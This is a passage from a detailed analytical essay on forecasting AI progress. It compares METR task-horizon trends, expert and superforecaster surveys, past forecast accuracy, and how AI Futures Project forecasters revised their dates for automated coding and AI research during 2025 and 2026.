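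But Ivanov's models aren't OpenAI's. As Mowshowitz observes, OpenAI's base models hardly improved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so pretraining can't have supplied close to half of the company's progress in that time. If its share was a tenth, the expected speed-up is only 1.6-fold, or about six extra points by November, which is about five months of ordinary progress. With only a few models released since February, noise could easily hide a gain of that size. The missing break is therefore less puzzling than the factor of seven suggests.

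### Which indicator should a forecaster follow?

Loss and capability scores for OpenAI's models have now diverged twice. As nostalgebraist points out, the models' ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while loss was almost flat. In 2026, loss fell quickly, but ECI scores kept rising at the same pace as before. A forecaster relying on loss would have seen almost no change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the measured horizon on METR's second task suite rose from four minutes to 6.6 hours.

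Forecasts of AC over the next year or two should therefore give much more weight to measurements of finished models than to loss. AC depends on what a company's agents can do with all the reasoning and tools they have, and horizons at least measure agents under those conditions.

Loss still deserves some weight as an early warning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning on OpenAI's better base models has only just started, some of the gain may not have reached METR's chart yet. A forecaster might therefore give more probability to doubling times shorter than 3.6 months while keeping the same central estimate.

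It will take a while to find out whether that was right. Suppose horizon growth becomes 1.6 times as fast, doubling every 2.25 months. By June 2027 the best horizon would be about 230 hours instead of 100, a difference no larger than the possible error in METR's human timings. By December 2027 it would be about 1,500 hours instead of 330, and the difference would be clear if METR has tasks long enough to measure horizons of that length.

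Loss may also become a worse indicator if people start to regulate by it. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. Lorica, citing Anthropic's reply, notes that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if his results carry over to the leading companies. The loss curve would then flatten while agents kept improving, much as it did at OpenAI before 2026.

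Forecasts of SAR or TED-AI in the 2030s, however, depend on whether the inputs can keep growing for years, and METR's chart contains no information about that. These forecasts should give less weight to the latest horizon than to chip orders, spending on training, the supply of good data, and evidence that AI is improving pretraining. Pachocki thinks such improvements could produce an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027.

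## What do expert surveys and forecasting panels add?

Compute models and horizon extrapolations leave out whatever their developers didn't think to include. People who work on AI may know of obstacles that these methods miss, and a survey can collect the views of thousands of them. But group forecasts made since 2023 give dates from 2028 to 2116 for the arrival of AI that outdoes people. Much of that spread comes from how the organisers worded the question and whom they asked.

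### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Together they gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, the 50% date was 2060.

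AI Impacts also asked 774 of the 2023 respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for this question was 2116.

The two questions describe almost the same event. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that occupations are just bundles of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore jobs that people want a human to do, such as being a priest, and to judge whether automation was feasible rather than whether anyone would adopt it.

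The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date, the 774 researchers considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably choose a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. The gap also appeared in an earlier survey of 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than the date for every task.

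A 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from the question's wording. By comparison, choosing between the two disputed horizon requirements for AC, one work week or three work years, changes the date from a horizon extrapolation by about two years at METR's current rate.

The answers about AI research, which matter most for SAR, are also hard to reconcile. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Yet the whole group gave a 10% chance that AI would beat people at everything, which includes AI research, by 2027.

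Some of this conflict comes from how AI Impacts combined the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then merged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps involve judgement calls. For example, if nine out of ten researchers see a 2% chance of a milestone by 2030 and the tenth is certain of it, the median is 2% but the mean is almost 12%.

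### The panels in 2026

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, while the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. Most of LEAP's experts don't build AI. The 277 who answered its *Wave 2* (2025) were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. LEAP also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments on world events.

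The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI in this sense requires less skill than TED-AI, which has to match the top experts, but the cost limit and the need for a commercial release could delay AGI.

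The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2039 to about 20% and moves their 50% date to the late 2050s.

LEAP's AGI forecasts also need careful reading, because panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not AGI directly. A similar question caused a mistake in LEAP's first report, which gave 23% as the probability of "rapid" AI progress when panelists had been forecasting how the panel would later answer. If everyone expects the panel to split 77 to 23 against "rapid", the expected share is 23% even though nobody thinks "rapid" will win. The institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing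 LEAP*, after readers noticed the mistake.

As of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The question had drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, but its definition of AGI is odd. Longterm Wiki lists the four requirements: passing a hard Turing test, assembling a model Ferrari or something equivalent, and reaching set scores on an academic test and a coding test. AI might not meet the assembly requirement until years after it can do all office work. But 80,000 Hours notes that nothing in the definition requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so AI could also meet it while being unable to do most remote jobs.

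In November 2026, Sentinel, a small forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, more than halving the remaining wait. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) links the new urgency among experts to AI that speeds up research.

| Group | Asked | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
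| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | AGI, including robotics | 2033 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 |

The dates for AI researchers are the oldest in the table, and newer surveys don't replace them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is an opinion about policy, and researchers could hold it because they expect AI soon or because they worry about what it will do whenever it arrives.

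### How past forecasts scored

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table gives the main questions. Its last row comes from *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* (If Anyone Builds It).

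| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of LEAP) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (contest programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above LEAP's averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
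| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters) | July 2025 |

The researchers' forecast of 2054 comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 respondents, and it was 28 years too late. They had made similar mistakes about simpler tasks. In 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027. By 2023, when AI could arguably do this already, they had moved the date to 2025.

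Todd offers a rule of thumb, rather than a score, for company leaders' forecasts. What they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Being off by up to a factor of three is tolerable over six months but not over years. In January 2025, company leaders were predicting AGI in two to five years. Multiplying those times by one to three gives a range of 2027 to 2040.

Forecasters did better on other scorecards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The misses were moderate, but all three forecasts were too low.

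One group of forecasters correctly expected FrontierMath scores to reach about 40% by the end of 2025, while most LEAP panelists underestimated progress, expecting less than 32% a year later. So the choice of forecasters matters a lot, even on a narrow question with a clear answer.

Whether extending a trend would have done better on FrontierMath depends on the starting score. Epoch AI gives the score before 2025 as 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's o3 is included. A forecaster at the end of 2025 who assumed that the odds of solving a problem would keep growing as fast as they had that year would have predicted a score of 91% by September 2026 using the 2% starting score, close to the actual 94%, but only 55% using the 24% one.

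The evidence from revenue is also mixed. At the start of 2025, extrapolating the previous year's 3.1-fold growth would have given $62 billion for the end of 2026, well below the superforecasters' $90 billion. A year later, the same method would have given $141 billion. The third-quarter rate of $108 billion was already above the superforecasters' forecast, so the later extrapolation may well turn out closest. But the method improved mainly because revenue grew faster in 2025.

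Todd's review covers only one period of fast progress, and groups that always expect fast progress look skilled in such a period, whatever their reasons. Even then, some forecasters predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and later revised that to about 75%. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue this year may also prove too high.

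### LEAP's forecast of METR's own chart

LEAP also asked about time horizons, so its forecasts can be compared directly with the trend. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Panelists forecast what the longest 80% horizon would be at the end of 2026, and the year when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks of eight hours or more. The last two rows of the table extend the trend from that 1.5 hours.

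| Forecast | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 80% success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Trend, doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Trend, doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |

The experts' median forecast for December matches METR's original trend of horizons doubling every seven months, although recent models had been improving faster. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already close to the experts' year-end forecast.

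It's harder now to tell which forecasts are most accurate, because METR has changed its tasks. If today's best 80% horizon is in the usual range of 4.5 to 7 hours, the four-month trend and Todd, who predicted 6 hours, were both more accurate than the panel. If it is just under two hours, as a flatter curve would imply, every forecast in the table was too high, though that would mostly mean the new tasks are harder.

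The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings. If that growth lasts from the end of 2026 until some time in 2030, horizons double only about every two and a half to three years. The experts as a group therefore expected the old trend to hold until December and growth then to fall to about a quarter of that rate or less. A shortage of chips or money could slow progress, but nothing known in May pointed to such a sharp slowdown in January. More likely, the experts read the first answer off the chart and guessed the second from a general sense that an eight-hour task is a lot of work.

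This also limits how far LEAP can confirm a horizon extrapolation. Panelists knew the current record, and many had presumably seen METR's chart, so their agreement with the seven-month trend isn't independent evidence for it. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 answered before the chart existed, but their answers are the most out of date.

### Who answers

The results of an expert survey depend on who counts as an expert. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median respondent expected AI to be capable of 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were more confident in them than people at the two general conferences, and the difference was statistically significant for every forecast. People who expect human-level AI soon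 are presumably more likely to attend a conference about it.

The difference is even larger between AI company staff and everyone else. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, compared with 5% of American workers, think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

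Selection may explain part of this gap, since people who doubt that AI will matter rarely join Anthropic, and its staff have a financial interest in its success. But the staff also use better models and see what is coming next. When Sacher and colleagues asked people who use AI at work how much time it saves, 59% of the staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of the public. Some of that difference may be exaggeration, given how badly developers judged their own speed in METR's trial, and some of it is probably real. A survey can't separate the two, so neither averaging the staff's answers with the public's nor ignoring the staff is obviously right.

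AI Impacts avoids the worst selection bias by contacting everyone who published in certain venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The sample is therefore fairly representative of AI researchers, but many of them work on one kind of algorithm and have never tried to forecast the whole field.

### How quickly groups change their minds

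Large surveys are slow to produce results. AI Impacts ran its 2024 survey in December of that year, and in July 2025 one of its staff wrote in a comment on *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results should be out soon. Between those dates, the longest task horizon of any AI agent roughly doubled.

People also revise their views less than you might expect from the news. LEAP asked panelists twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The longest measured task horizon grew about fivefold between the two surveys. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This may be reasonable, because someone who already expected AI to matter as much as electricity by 2040 needn't change that view when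 agents get better at software in 2026.

It is more troubling that the revisions have been toward earlier dates. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. Researchers' forecasts moved up by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The Metaculus median was 50 years away in 2020 and has since moved to 2033, and many later events have also come sooner than the panels expected. So perhaps one should subtract a few years from any group forecast.

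That correction would have failed in 2025, when the Metaculus date moved later by two years. FutureSearch, which tracks well-known forecasters, found that most of them also moved to later dates in 2025, and that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to earlier ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when researchers who had answered an earlier survey were asked again in 2019, their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small for the change to be significant. Groups seem to react to the latest year or two of progress, as trend-followers do, but with more delay.

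### What people know that a chart doesn't

The best argument for surveys is that respondents can account for obstacles that benchmarks don't measure. An economist knows how long firms take to reorganise, and an engineer may know that a method is close to its limit. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Inferring economic effects directly from METR's chart would have produced a worse forecast.

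Surveys are therefore more useful for forecasts about most paid work than about software. They help little with AC, because no large survey includes a question about when a company would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI, and the answers to LEAP's horizon questions mostly follow METR's old trend with a slowdown added. For SAR, the closest figure is the 5% chance by 2033 from the 2023 survey, whose respondents were already wrong about Python.

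The panels are more useful for TED-AI, although their dates are unreliable. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and their median forecast gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. A forecaster who is nearly certain of TED-AI by 2030 should be able to explain what those experts have missed. It is fair to start with their underestimate of AI progress on FrontierMath, but that benchmark covers only mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

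## How have forecasters changed their use of the trend since 2025?

Since 2025, the dates forecasters expect and how heavily they rely on task horizons have often changed separately. In 2025, several well-known forecasters moved to later dates while still treating METR's chart as their best evidence. In 2026, the same forecasters moved to earlier dates and relied on the chart less.

### 2025: later dates from the same chart

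*AI 2027* came out in April 2025, a few weeks after METR's chart. It tells the story of a fictional AI company and gives numerical forecasts in appendices. Events in the story happen earlier than the authors' median forecasts, but close to the years that most of them considered most likely. The median can be later than the most likely year because AI might take decades longer than expected but can't arrive before today. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that any particular detail of such a story is unlikely. The authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to AIs developing the goals they have in the story.

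The scenario's coding milestone was the superhuman coder, which is somewhat more demanding than AC. In its horizon curve, each doubling took less time than the one before, and the model behind it gave medians of 2027 to 2028. With Lifland's settings, the model gave December 2028, but he forecast 2030 because he suspected that it contained mistakes and left things out. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate, but three months later he expected SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. If that forecast is right, the model's date was too late, and his adjustment to 2030 increased the error.

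By August 2025, task horizons were growing faster, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, moved his forecast later because the much bigger jump he had thought plausible hadn't come. He cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

In Greenblatt's forecast, four of the six to seven and a half years until full automation of AI research came from the chart, and the rest came from his judgement. He expected horizons to double every 170 days, which put 80% success on month-long tasks four years away. He then allowed about two years to get from there to full automation of research engineering, and between three months and a year and a half more to automate the rest of AI research. These steps add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033.

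His main disagreement with Kokotajlo was about whether the trend would speed up, which the data they shared couldn't settle. Greenblatt gave a 10–15% chance that doublings would come twice as fast as he expected on the way to month-long tasks, and put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. Doubling the pace would cut the four years to two.

Two people could also reasonably move their forecasts in opposite directions after seeing the same readings. Someone who had given AGI even odds of arriving by 2027 needed something like the missing jump, and should have moved their forecast later without it. Someone who had given it less than 10% had probably doubted that horizons would keep growing so fast, and should have moved their forecast earlier. A change of date therefore doesn't show how much weight a forecaster gives to horizons unless you also know what they expected beforehand.

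In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, with a superhuman coder in 2032. The group had improved its modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and now expected less help from AI that could do only part of the coding. This change moved the forecast more than all the data since April, and METR's chart had little to do with the delay.

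METR's chart remained central to the model. The forecasters preferred it to expert opinion, revenue and comparisons with the brain, and called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. They still gave revenue some weight in their personal views.

The two main forecasters both had limited trust in the result. Lifland's 80% range for AC ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo felt strongly that AC was less than five years away. He saw that this conflicted with the model's result, but mostly deferred to the model because he trusted no other single method more.

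### Early 2026: one parameter, 21 years

METR's Kwa soon criticized the new model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), counting 33 parameters and objecting to how strongly the results depended on horizons. One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before, and changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspected that horizons are too poorly defined to estimate this parameter precisely, and suggested that even rough estimates of uplift would give a narrower range.

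Kwa's formulas make it possible to check that suggestion. Suppose uplift was 1.25x at the start of 2025 and 1.6x a year later. If uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the work AI does, then f rose from 20% to 37.5% that year. If f follows a logistic curve and effective compute grows steadily, f reaches 99% in late 2031, close to Kwa's date of about 2032. A simple exponential trend in horizons that put AC in the 2040s would be hard to reconcile with such a rapid rise in uplift.

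But if the earlier uplift was 1.43x instead of 1.25x, f was already 30%, and 99% automation doesn't arrive until 2041. No survey or trial from that period is precise enough to distinguish 1.25x from 1.43x. Measurements of uplift can rule out some of the slow forecasts, but only if they are much better than those made in 2025.

Some forecasters still relied on the chart. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years to AGI, although its author expected horizon growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. The argument is that a slowdown wouldn't undo the gains already made. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons are about ten times as long as they would have been if they had doubled every seven months. At the slower rate, that tenfold gain would take about two more years. Anyone who had expected the slower rate should therefore move their AGI dates about two years earlier, even if growth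 returns to that rate immediately.

Greenblatt reversed his August update in February and March. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 rose from 15% to about 26%. (He also gives 30%, but for a slightly easier milestone, where a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to AI from 2020.)

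Several new models had beaten his expectations, and he had also tried agents on far larger tasks than METR's. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, his agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Both projects were easy to check and needed few new ideas. An agent could write its own tests and keep fixing its program until it passed, so a bad early decision seldom ruined the result. On a research problem that experts had already worked hard to optimise, the agents made a few days' to just over a week's progress.

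Greenblatt concluded that horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, not four times as he had expected. He thought horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, a much smaller gap than OpenAI's later figures suggest. By these ratios, a model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite would have a horizon of four to six hours on company work and about six weeks on easily checked software tasks.

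This made METR's particular number less informative to him but gave him a new reason to expect AI sooner. He believed that growth on easily checked tasks had already become faster than exponential, because an agent that reliably notices and repairs its mistakes has no obvious limit on how long it can work. In August he had doubted that this would matter much before agents could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. His view is one person's reading of a few very large projects, and he was using software he had built to get the most out of the models.

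### April to July: the last forecasts that rested on the chart

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their next update in April. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. They still called METR's trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding, so this time new horizon data moved their dates. METR had released a new task suite that showed a steeper trend, and the latest models had kept following the faster trend.

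Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that AC requires from three years to one and shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Lifland chose 4.5). By a rough calculation, the change in doubling time mattered more. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour in February 2026. If horizons kept doubling every 5.5 months from there, they would reach three work years in late 2031. Doubling every four months brings that date forward by 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one work year brings it forward by another six.

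Even then, the plain exponential gives a date of October 2029, more than a year after his median. His median is earlier because, in the model, doublings get easier and AI speeds up AI research, so horizons grow faster than exponentially. Forecasters who say that horizons support a date of 2028 may therefore be combining METR's data with an acceleration that the data don't yet show.

The update also drew on evidence unrelated to horizons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some AI company researchers the forecasters respected kept predicting that automated AI research was very close. The forecasters gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies had expected AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then. In the comments under the post, Kokotajlo and colleagues were already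 looking for a replacement for the chart. According to one comment, a solid trend in uplift would be "significantly better than the METR trend".

By the summer, some people had stopped changing their forecasts when new measurements matched the trend. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, listed the year's evidence. Horizons had kept doubling every four months, as Wiblin had expected, so this didn't change the forecast. Wiblin still brought the forecast forward by about a year, because useful agents had arrived early, revenue had grown very rapidly and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research.

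This is mostly the right way to treat a trend one already believes in. It isn't quite right for anyone who had seriously worried that the trend would break, since each new measurement that fits the trend makes an early break less likely. Even as he moved his forecast later in 2025, Greenblatt argued that the year's growth was evidence against the idea that progress had peaked shortly after GPT-4.

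Wiblin observes that the best models had also reached the upper limit of what METR could measure, and quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in March that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI was far off. Christiano thought that one to four years was consistent with existing trends. In earlier years a short horizon had been a good reason to rule out very early dates, but forecasters could no longer use horizons that way once METR couldn't measure the upper end.

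### August 2026: uplift moves ahead of horizons

In August the AI Futures Project stopped using horizons alone to estimate how much compute AC requires, and began using uplift and revenue as well. It made the change because people don't agree on what horizon would qualify a system as an AC, and they disagree strongly about how much the growth of horizons should accelerate as effective compute rises.

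The forecasters gave uplift the most weight of the three methods. Horizons got less than half the weight, whereas until then they alone had set the requirement. The forecasters still considered horizons easier to measure than uplift and more closely related to coding ability than revenue is. The measurement advantage had shrunk since May, when METR warned about long horizons.

The dates hardly reacted to the change in method. The August figures below come from Lifland and colleagues.

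| Forecaster | AC median, December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 | 80% range in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

In the last two columns, the group also assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Previously, some members had explicitly assumed this, while the documentation implied the opposite. A small part of the movement since April may therefore come from a change in what the group was forecasting.

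### How the uplift method works

The simple version of the method takes three numbers: today's coding uplift, the time in which uplift minus one doubles, and the uplift that corresponds to AC. If today's uplift is u, the uplift at AC is U and the doubling time is D, then

months to wait = D × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians of 2x, 20x and five months give about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028. His forecast date was six months earlier because the full model also lets AI speed up its own development and lets the doubling time shrink as AC gets closer.

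All three inputs involve guesswork. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treated the 1.04x from METR's second trial as roughly a lower bound. The figure from Anthropic's April survey was 4x, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole. Uplift at AC is 32x in the full model, but Kokotajlo lowered it to 20x because AI can be able to do coding tasks even if it does them less efficiently than people.

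The doubling time has the weakest support. It starts from two surveys of Anthropic staff, between which uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The newer model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for that gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The two survey results also aren't directly comparable, because the 1.25x figure is a median among staff chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean.

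Kokotajlo argued that exaggeration by staff wouldn't matter much if it stayed constant. That is true if staff overstate the part AI adds (uplift minus one) by the same factor each time, but even a small error in the early answer would change the growth estimate a lot, because uplift minus one is so small near 1x. If the true starting figure had been 1.1x instead of 1.25x, uplift minus one would have grown thirtyfold over those seven months instead of twelvefold.

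The next table changes Kokotajlo's inputs one at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of uplift minus one | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x delays the forecast date by less than four months. The equivalent disagreement about horizons, whether AC requires a work week or three work years, moves the date by about 26 months at METR's current rate, so the group had a good reason to prefer uplift. But current uplift is less well measured than current horizons. It could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2x to 4x, a range that moves the date by 20 months, so the total uncertainty may not have fallen much. Better experiments could reduce the uncertainty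 about uplift, though, whereas no experiment on METR's tasks can settle which horizon counts as AC.

### Comparing reality with the scenario

Kokotajlo also used a method that needs no horizon requirement. The group compares real events with *AI 2027*, estimates how fast they are moving relative to the scenario, and adjusts the scenario's remaining dates to match. In August it estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. The method gives AC in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

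Both dates imply that the story reaches AC about 20 months after publication. At 90% of the story's pace, AC would arrive around February 2027, and at 70%, around September 2027. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier to account for this method. His model's median was about half a year later than the method's mid-2027 date, so a one-month shift gave the method a weight of roughly a fifth.

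The measures behind the average differ widely. The group counted public attention to AI as its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen showed no progress. China had also apparently not nationalised its AI projects, although the scenario predicted it would. Uplift was far behind the scenario too, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. A method based mostly on uplift can therefore give different results from one that tracks the scenario, even though the same people run both.

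### November 2026: a forecast almost without horizons

The biggest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main cause of the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they derived an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7x. Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of at least that much acceleration by November. The 1.7x estimate also put research uplift five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August it had been one of the measures furthest behind the story.

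The group used several methods, most of them new.

| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's own estimates of their speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing gain in research uplift from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
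| Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software without needing more chips | some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | August's model, keeping only runs with 1.7x acceleration in November | February 2027 |

None of the first five uses task horizons. The filtered model still uses them, with the same settings as in August, but its results also depend on a strict test. The forecasters ran the model many times with different parameters and discarded every run in which acceleration didn't match METR's estimate.

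Filtering a forecast's simulation runs can change how much weight task horizons get, even if nobody intends it. In an invented example, a third method has 30% of the weight before filtering, and 1% of its runs pass the filter, compared with 4% of all other runs. After filtering, that method has only about 10% of the weight. Horizon-based runs lose weight in the same way if they rarely contain an acceleration as large as 1.7x.

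The filter's results also depend on which facts the runs must match. When the group added its estimate that acceleration had been 1.2x in May, the forecast dates moved later than February 2027, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower growth than in most of the runs that had passed the filter. The forecast now depends on runs that were very unlikely under the model in August, so the February date shows mainly that the model needs repair. The forecasters looked for the fault but reached no strong conclusions.

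The group made its largest revision without a new horizon measurement, ten days before METR published its 27-hour estimate. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from that estimate, it will reach about 330 hours, or two work months, at 50% success in December 2027. Anyone who expects SAR by then must believe either that a two-month horizon is enough or that growth will soon speed up sharply. Giving horizons substantial weight would make the forecast later.

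### Who still has reason to use the chart?

There is a good argument that the chart misled people about when AI would start to speed up AI research. *METR Time Horizons* guessed that a horizon of six work months, expected in early 2028, would be enough to roughly double the speed of a company's research. In 2025, Greenblatt thought a substantial speed-up might begin when agents had an 80% horizon of one month. If METR is right about Anthropic, research there had sped up nearly twofold when the best public models had a 50% horizon of only 27 hours. Six work months is about 37 times as long as that, and although Anthropic's internal models are stronger than the public ones, their horizons are hardly 37 times longer.

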